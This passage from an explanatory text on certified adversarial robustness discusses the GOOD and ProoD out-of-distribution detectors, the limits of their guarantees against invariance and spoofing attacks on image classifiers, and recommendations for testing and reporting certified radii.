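A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top label. Networks can be very confident about inputs that belong to none of their classes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces GOOD, a method that uses interval bounds to compute an upper bound on the network's confidence anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball around an unfamiliar image. Training on a large collection of assorted photographs lowers this bound. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which fits none of the CIFAR-10 classes,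 the confidence provably stays below 22.7 percent under changes of up to 0.01. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10 percent.

This reduces accuracy much less than certifying constant labels does. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 90.1 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 71.2 percent for a network trained with interval bounds to keep its labels constant within a slightly smaller radius, 2/255. GOOD requires robustness only around images that the network doesn't have to classify.

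Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, reduced the cost further by adding a small certified detector, which estimates the probability that an image is of a familiar kind. When this probability is low, the combined system, ProoD, spreads its confidence evenly over all the classes. If q is the highest value that the detector's estimate can reach in the ball and K is the number of classes, then

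confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × q.

With ten classes and q = 0.2, the confidence can't exceed 28 percent. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 94.99 percent, compared with 95.01 percent for an ordinary network.

The table shows how often, in percent, a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50. In the last two columns, an attacker has altered the unfamiliar images to raise the classifier's confidence in them. The true worst case lies between the result of the best attack found and the guaranteed value.

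| Method, familiar images and ℓ∞ radius | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Best attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, MNIST digits, 0.3 | Clothing | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| GOOD, MNIST digits, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| GOOD, house numbers, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| GOOD, CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100, other everyday objects | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
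| ProoD, CIFAR-10, 0.01 | House numbers | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| ProoD, nine kinds of animal, 0.01 | Flowers | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |

The guarantee almost vanishes for handwritten letters. Some letters look just like digits, and a change of 0.3 can probably turn others into legible digits. A network that had low confidence throughout the ball around such a letter would also have low confidence on real digits. This kind of certificate is therefore also limited when a ball crosses a true boundary.

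Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, can prove a useful limit on the false positive rate under attack. A defender has to set a confidence threshold for accepting images, but cannot yet prove a useful limit on how many altered unfamiliar images would pass it.

#### Would these detectors catch the attacks on certified classifiers?

Detectors that reject unusual inputs would probably miss most invariance attacks. An 8 that someone has turned into a 3 is still a digit, so a good detector should accept it, and the classifier can then assign the wrong label with high confidence. An update program with a new web address also looks like an ordinary program. A detector might flag strokes in 40 percent grey, which are rare in clean MNIST digits. But Tramèr and colleagues already used an image generator to pick plausible candidates in their pixel-count search,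 and an attacker could do the same to avoid detection.

The guarantees also do not cover spoofed inputs, which are altered versions of familiar images. Meinke and colleagues exclude these from their method, although they argue that some alterations are so unusual that a detector should treat the altered image as unfamiliar. But the smooth brightness changes that Ghiasi and colleagues used leave a photograph looking natural. An attacker who knows the detector could also add the detector's score to the terms that the search minimises.

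These detectors protect against a different attack, in which someone alters an irrelevant image until the classifier confidently assigns it to a class. Certified constancy does not protect against this attack, because a classifier can have a large certified radius at an image that belongs to none of its classes.

### Testing and reporting certificates

Without these proofs, testers can still measure how often certified balls cross a true boundary. They would search the ball around each item in a random sample of certified test items, by program and by hand, for an input that seems to belong to another class. Several people would then label these candidates, mixed with unaltered items as a check. When people agree on a new class, the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong about that candidate, so testers don't need to run the classifier on it. The MNIST study by Tramèr and colleagues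 needed only 4,000 human judgements.

A stricter version of certified accuracy would count an item only if its label is right and certified and no tester has found another class inside its ball. For the MNIST model at radius 0.4, people saw a new digit in 37 of the 100 automatically altered images, so the score could be at most 63 percent instead of 87. If the digits altered by hand are typical, it could be at most 12 percent. A better search could find more class changes and lower the score further. Because a poor search would give a higher score, testers should also report how they searched.

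In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to give users context for interpreting a radius. A radius of 2 means little by itself, because all or none of the other items in a dataset might lie within that distance of the certified one. They suggest using Instance Space Analysis, which maps how well a dataset covers the possible inputs.

However, distances between clean items aren't enough. For the item at −0.3 on the line, a report should give the certified radius (0.6), the distance to the nearest item of the other class (1.2), and the distance to the nearest known change of true class (0.3). The first two numbers alone would make the classifier with the threshold at 0.3 look safe.

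Researchers usually describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which implies that the input is clean and correctly labelled. Cullen and colleagues prefer to call it a bound on the distance to the nearest example with a different predicted class. That description is still true if the input is already adversarial and the nearest change of label would restore the correct one.

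A report should also name the distance measure, since an attacker can choose another. By Cullen and colleagues' formula for converting between measures, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

They also want fuller comparisons of computing time, memory and how easily the work can be split across machines. A competition for verification software compares interval-bound methods on shared hardware, but leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

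#### One signal among several

Cullen and colleagues suggest treating a certificate as one of several measures of risk, alongside fixed rules, other screening programs and human reviewers. They leave open how to combine these, and whether later stages should be given the radius.

One cautious rule would be to let a small radius trigger more checks but never let a large radius cancel a check triggered by another signal. An attacker would then gain less from a certificate for a wrong label. However, reviewers would have more work, and an attacker could flood them with forced refusals.

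#### Is partial protection still protection?

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't make a system completely secure, but reply that people who hear "guarantee" may neglect other defences, which would turn certification into "security theatre". They also consider the objection that certificates are still tools for specialists, and answer that non-specialists will rely on them too and may misread them.

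This reply is a prediction about how people behave, made without citing any study of people who use certificates. It is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the organisation. A company that adds certification and keeps all its other checks loses nothing through complacency.

In the earlier experiments on both digits and text, networks with certified training missed changes in meaning more often than ordinary networks did. This weakness exists whether or not anyone relies on the certificate.
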